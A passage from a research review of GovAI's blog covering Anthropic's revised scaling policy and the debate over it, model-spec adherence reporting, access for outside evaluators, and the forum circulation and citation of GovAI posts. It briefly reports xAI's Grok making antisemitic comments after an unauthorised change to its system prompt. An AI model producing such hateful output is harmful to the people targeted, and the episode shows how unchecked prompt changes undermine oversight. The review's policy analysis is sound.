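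Nine days later GovAI published *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who had led the 2023 expert survey under the name Jonas Schuett. The analysis gives a collective action problem as the main reason for the change. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models come out before such trials end. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

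The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises on its own to keep its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model. Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company decided to go ahead.

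Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy update at first but largely came to support it. They saw three options for the company. It could honor its promise to pause and fall behind. It could leave the promise in place but use an escape clause when the time came to pause, which would give it a reason to play down the risk. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer more transparency in return, which they thought was best.

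Williams and Freund still worried that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report, while carrying on, would do less than a pause to show the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They also worried that other companies might weaken their own policies without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself. The policy required outside review of a Risk Report only if a model passed a very high capability threshold and Anthropic had also heavily redacted the report. They thought Anthropic could have promised more with little downside, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

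Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agreed that it was better to admit the change than to hide it, but thought Williams and Freund underestimated the downsides of their third option. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (1 April 2026), he argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on when deciding whether to support the company. Its employees had repeatedly told critics that the policy was binding. In his view, the broken promises make new ones less credible, whether from Anthropic or anyone else, and make agreements between labs and governments harder to reach.

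Part of the disagreement is about the escape clause. Williams and Freund were less troubled by the loss of the pause commitment because the clause had always made it conditional. But the version Mowshowitz quotes applied only if another developer had reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It did not excuse Anthropic if Anthropic reached the threshold first, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was now arguably in the lead. Mowshowitz seems right about this, and the old commitment was worth more than Williams and Freund suggest. Version 3.0 does call for stronger safeguards if Anthropic has a clear lead, but Anthropic would presumably decide whether it does.

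Anthropic (2026) had issued three more versions by the end of May. Version 3.1 (2 April) made explicit that the company can still choose to pause. Version 3.2 (29 April) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This partly addresses Williams and Freund's complaint about self-assessment. Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

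The April update also shows how much the Roadmap's wording matters. One goal was to "launch" ambitious security research projects. Anthropic met it within six weeks and has since replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

### Checking whether models behave as promised

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* (20 February 2026), Chan asked developers to publish evidence that their models follow their model specs, the documents that describe how the models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, prohibits sexual content involving minors. Parents could use a spec to decide whether a chatbot suits their child, but only if the model follows it.

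Some of that evidence comes from observing the model's behaviour. Chan wanted developers to report test results for every behaviour in the spec or explain why they had none, to keep measuring after release, and to publish a list of serious violations. At the time, tests covered the specs unevenly. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex addressed the destruction of data, but included no clear test of whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should.

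The rest comes from how a company works, such as whether one person is responsible for the spec and whether staff can report serious breaches. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments after an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The safety framework xAI published the following month described no measures to prevent such changes.

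Outside researchers have begun to do this kind of checking. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about behaviour and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's document into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, and puts models under pressure over several turns of conversation.

Chan acknowledged that it is hard to know whether 98% adherence is meaningfully better than 95%, and that a low score may only mean that the behaviour is hard to teach. Companies that must report their failures might also write vaguer specs, or leave out whatever they expect to get wrong. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to give their specs to regulators, but it requires testing and reporting only for behaviour linked to large-scale risks.

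Two years earlier, in work published on 9 April 2024, Chan had suggested a more basic check. Developers who understand a new model should be able to predict its test results before running the tests. GovAI's *Alan Chan* page summarises the idea.

Outside testers could reduce the reliance on companies' own reports. GovAI's newest post, dated 6 November 2026, argues that readers need to know the conditions of a third-party evaluation to judge its credibility. A tester who found nothing dangerous after a few days with a model has shown much less than one who found nothing after months with full access.

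*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external testers' access is commonly short and limited, and that the EU's code asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. One of its co-authors works at GovAI. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard way to report such context alongside the results. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* also asks evaluators to state what claim a test was designed to check and what evidence they have that the result is valid. Better reporting can show readers how little access a tester had, but the developer still decides how much to give.

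### AI at work

GovAI has published less on its blog about AI's effect on jobs. A post of 26 June 2024 introduced "automation evaluations", tests meant to show which work AI could take over, so that governments can anticipate changes in the labour market.

A post dated 29 October 2026 reported a survey of 185 officials. According to GovAI's summary, most government workers use AI every day for routine tasks, but doubts about its accuracy and security are holding back wider use. Gallup found much lower use in the US at the end of 2025, when 21% of public-sector employees used AI daily or several times a week, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Use had doubled since 2023 and probably kept growing in 2026, but it is unlikely to have grown fast enough to close the gap in a year. The 185 officials were probably keener on AI than their colleagues, so it is safer to read "most government workers" as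 "most respondents".

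## How posts circulated on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and which were cited

GovAI's announcements appeared in full on the EA Forum, often on the same day as on its own site. Its research posts appeared there less often, usually as linkposts, which are short posts that link to an article elsewhere and let readers comment on it. Some also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where many readers work on or worry about AI risk.

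| On the EA Forum | Piece | Posted by | Form | Score | Comments | On GovAI's blog page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2021 | Research ideas | Anderljung | List, with a link to a document | 102 | 5 | Never |
| 29 October 2021 | Relaunch | GovAI | Full text | 53 | 0 | Same day |
| 21 December 2021 | Course on the economics of AI | Anton Korinek of GovAI | Announcement | 84 | 6 | 1 March 2022 |
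| 5 January 2022 | Annual report for 2021 | GovAI | Full text | 52 | 2 | Same day |
| Undated | *Sharing Powerful AI Models* | Shevlane | Linkpost | 11 | 3 | 20 January 2022 |
| 1 August 2022 | New policy team | Anderljung | Full text | 107 | 11 | Same day |
| 22 November 2022 | Toby Ord's report on the atomic bomb | A reader | Linkpost | 65 | 3 | Not a blog post |
| 21 December 2022 | Call for 2023 summer fellows | GovAI | Full text | 28 | 0 | Never |
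| 15 May 2023 | Expert survey | A reader | Link to the paper | 68 | 5 | 5 June 2023 |

The figures are from the EA Forum as of 1 February 2026, except those for Shevlane's linkpost, which are as of 6 February. A score is upvotes minus downvotes, with established users' votes weighted more heavily. It measures how much one community liked a post, not how many people read it, and is very weak evidence of whether any official read it.

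### Announcements

*Applications open*, a call for fellowship applications, is typical of what GovAI posted from its own account. It gave the selection criteria and timetable, and linked to GovAI's site for more information and the application form.

Anderljung announced the policy team on the forum from a personal account, and GovAI's site has the same text with small changes. In the forum version, GovAI gave application deadlines of 4 and 7 August and hoped to add two people. In the site version, GovAI writes that it will hire research scholars regularly. The site version still contains the phrase "leave a comment below", so someone probably copied the forum text and later removed the deadlines.

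The post about the policy team has the highest score in the table, but the discussion was mostly about careers. An undergraduate who asked whether GovAI had openings was told that it had used undergraduates as research assistants and might take very promising ones as fellows. Someone from Rethink Priorities, another research organisation, mentioned its own fellowships. Commenters said much less about the team's plans for work on compute, corporate governance and regulation.

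A reader commenting on GovAI's annual report asked about one of the funders it had thanked by name. GovAI replied that it had now removed the name because the donor wanted to be anonymous, a request missing from the original grant letter, but confirmed that the donor was a nonprofit with money from outside the AI industry. The same reader pointed out that the funder list on GovAI's conflict-of-interest page was out of date.

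### Work that appeared only on the forums

In June 2021, *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collected suggestions from GovAI's researchers for junior people looking for a project. Some projects would take a few months, and others could be enough for a PhD. The forum post listed the titles and linked to a Google document with the details. Four days later, Anderljung and Carlier used the accounts markusanderljung and apc to post it to the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for technical safety research, where its score was 29.

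GovAI's blog page has no entry for the list, probably because GovAI had only a placeholder website at the time. The blog's first two research posts, in 2022, were about structured access and compute funds, and both subjects had appeared among the list's 19 headings. One heading was about lessons from synthetic biology for structuring access to AI capabilities, and another was "Compute Funds".

GovAI's annual report for 2021 counts the list among the year's public work, along with two other EA Forum posts: Garfinkel's "Is Democracy a Fad?" and a survey on AI existential risk scenarios by Sam Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. The blog page includes neither of these two posts, nor the June 2021 announcement that GovAI was leaving Oxford. Readers of GovAI's own site alone will therefore miss much of what its researchers wrote for the public that year.

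### Shevlane on incentives and cost

Shevlane, posting as ts, introduced *Sharing Powerful AI Models* to the EA Forum in one short paragraph and asked for people's thoughts. One reader wanted to know what would get labs to offer structured access. Shevlane suggested five things:

- free software, so that each lab does not have to build its own system
- funding for research on security, such as how easily someone could steal a model at each level of access
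- a few labs that go first and set an example
- public advocacy
- a conference track for papers that document a shared model, even if they have no scientific findings yet

The reader liked the conference track and thought the software might be worth funding, but was less hopeful about advocacy because people were already demanding more transparency about AI models, and this did not seem to give companies a strong incentive. The objection was fair, and all five suggestions share this weakness, since a lab could ignore any of them. The blog post had a stronger idea, that governments might eventually require outside access, but Shevlane did not bring it up here.

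On LessWrong, a reader asked how much structured access would cost a lab compared with open-sourcing the model. Someone, probably Shevlane, replied that software could do much of the monitoring, but that a user's requests and the model's answers would not always reveal misuse. The reply added that a shared open-source system would help and that too few people were working on one. Another commenter doubted that labs would share their best research tools, which are hard to build and take still more work to make fit for public use. Technical standards might help with this.

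### Seger's four meanings

A reader shared Seger's post on the EA Forum and LessWrong under the title *4 ways to think about democratizing AI*, with a summary, a long quotation about Stability AI and an assessment. The reader thought the four meanings could help separate safer from riskier kinds of democratisation. For example, spreading AI's benefits seemed "robustly good", while spreading its use could help people who want to do harm. The distinction would also let a company stay committed to some kinds while admitting that others are dangerous.

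The EA Forum copy has no comments. On LessWrong, one commenter objected that Seger had missed half of what people mean by democratising a technology. Seger had used 3D printers as an example of a technology becoming cheaper and easier to use, but the commenter replied that 3D printers also let their owners decide what to make, and that Microsoft's promise to put AI into every application implied a similar freedom. Another commenter said that Microsoft already puts telemetry (software that reports back on how people use a product) into everything it sells, and asked whether that meant users were in charge of it.

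The telemetry reply is a good answer to the Microsoft example, but it doesn't refute the point about printers. People do use "democratise" to mean that individuals decide for themselves. Seger had already argued that letting them do so does not make a technology's governance democratic. But the commenter was describing how people use the word, while Seger was partly arguing about how they should use it.

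### The expert survey

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) appeared online in full on 11 May 2023. Four days later a reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, linked to it on the EA Forum. GovAI published its blog summary three weeks after that, so the forum post's 68 points and five comments were for the paper, not the blog summary.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two evaluators assess the paper. david_reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025) posted the results on the EA Forum in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, two years after the paper was first linked. Both evaluators rated the paper highly but raised problems with its sample, how it classified practices and how its results were interpreted.

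The LessWrong version, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, quotes a more specific criticism from an evaluator, who could not see how the paper's results supported its conclusion that labs needed to improve their risk management. The criticism looks right. Survey respondents said what labs should do, and their agreement that labs should commission outside audits does not show whether labs already do. The post called for a follow-up survey with respondents and question wording chosen more carefully.

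### How common linkposts were, and what happened after 2023

Linkposts were the usual way for a research post to reach the forums, but most research posts may not have reached them at all. Of eight from January 2022 to February 2024, only Shevlane's and Seger's are known to have had a linkpost of their own, and the survey had its link to the paper. There seems to be nothing for the other five:

- the April 2022 post on compute funds by Anderljung and colleagues
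- the June 2023 proposal for information-sharing by Mulani and Whittlestone
- the July 2023 post on the UK summit by Garfinkel and Heim
- the August 2023 post on misuse by Anderljung and Hazell
- the February 2024 post on compute efficiency by Heim and Pilz

Some linkposts could still be hiding under other titles, as Seger's did.

There is less evidence for the period after 2023. The newest item on the EA Forum's page for GovAI is the survey link of 15 May 2023, but the page lists only posts that someone has tagged. It omits Shevlane's linkpost, Seger's linkpost and the 2025 evaluation, all of which were on the forum. The lack of later items could therefore be partly due to missing tags, though posting may well have declined too.

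### Citations of the posts themselves

There is no reliable count of how often people have cited GovAI's blog posts. Some posts share a title with the paper they summarise, so a search by title mixes the two. The survey summary and its paper have separate suggested citations. GovAI's web addresses have also changed, which makes counting harder. A ranking of the most-cited posts would be guesswork, but some individual citations are clear.

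*On the UK Summit*, a long LessWrong round-up, lists Garfinkel and Heim's post among the proposals made before the Bletchley summit. It credits Heim alone and dates the post 10 July 2023, a day later than GovAI does. Mowshowitz's April 2026 article on Anthropic's safety policy disputes the reasoning in Williams and Freund's GovAI post at length. It is the clearest case of a writer engaging with a post's argument, and it shows that GovAI's blog still had readers in this community well after 2023.

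Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists the misuse post by Anderljung and Hazell as a GovAI publication dated 8 August 2023. The entry is useful because GovAI no longer lists the post. The same bibliography credits *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* (Anderljung 2022) to the EA Forum, though it is also on GovAI's site, so a search for links to governance.ai would miss that entry.

The 2021 list of research ideas, which was never on the blog, has also been cited. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series on the EA Forum, cites the list, by Anderljung and Carlier, for the claim that compute may be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. Effective Thesis' *Governance of artificial intelligence*, a page of suggested topics for student theses, quotes the list on whether governments should set up compute funds. GovAI's main blog post on why compute is governable came out in February 2024,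 more than two and a half years after the list.

Citations of the papers are separate from citations of the blog posts. *Position Paper* (2024), which argues that access to models should be a key concern in AI governance, cites Shevlane's paper on structured access, not the blog post. In *Democratising AI*, Seger summarised the democratisation paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in May 2023, which also counts as reuse of the paper.

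None of these citations of posts comes from a government document, a think-tank report or a newspaper. Officials may still have read the posts, since people in government often use ideas without citing them, and a researcher who has read both a post and the paper based on it will normally cite the paper. Forum scores are also a poor measure of influence. Shevlane's linkpost scored only 11, but by 2023 GovAI was asking experts whether labs should give researchers API access.

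### Carnegie Council's version of Seger's post

On 23 February 2024 the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a US nonprofit, published an article by Seger with the same title as the blog post. The article keeps much of the post's opening but is a substantial revision. The third meaning, the democratisation of "benefits" in the post, is now the democratisation of "profits", as in Seger's paper. Each of the four meanings has a new section on goals and, in most cases, a fuller one on methods.

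Seger also added a warning about wider use, with the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from it, but someone could use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. Seger replaced the passage about the irony of Stability AI deciding on everyone's behalf with a more general argument that democratising AI is not good in itself, and that its value depends on whether it serves the interests and preferences of the people it affects. For that reason Seger puts democratising governance ahead of the other three kinds.

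The article links to the paper but does not mention GovAI, whose blog had published an earlier version a year before.
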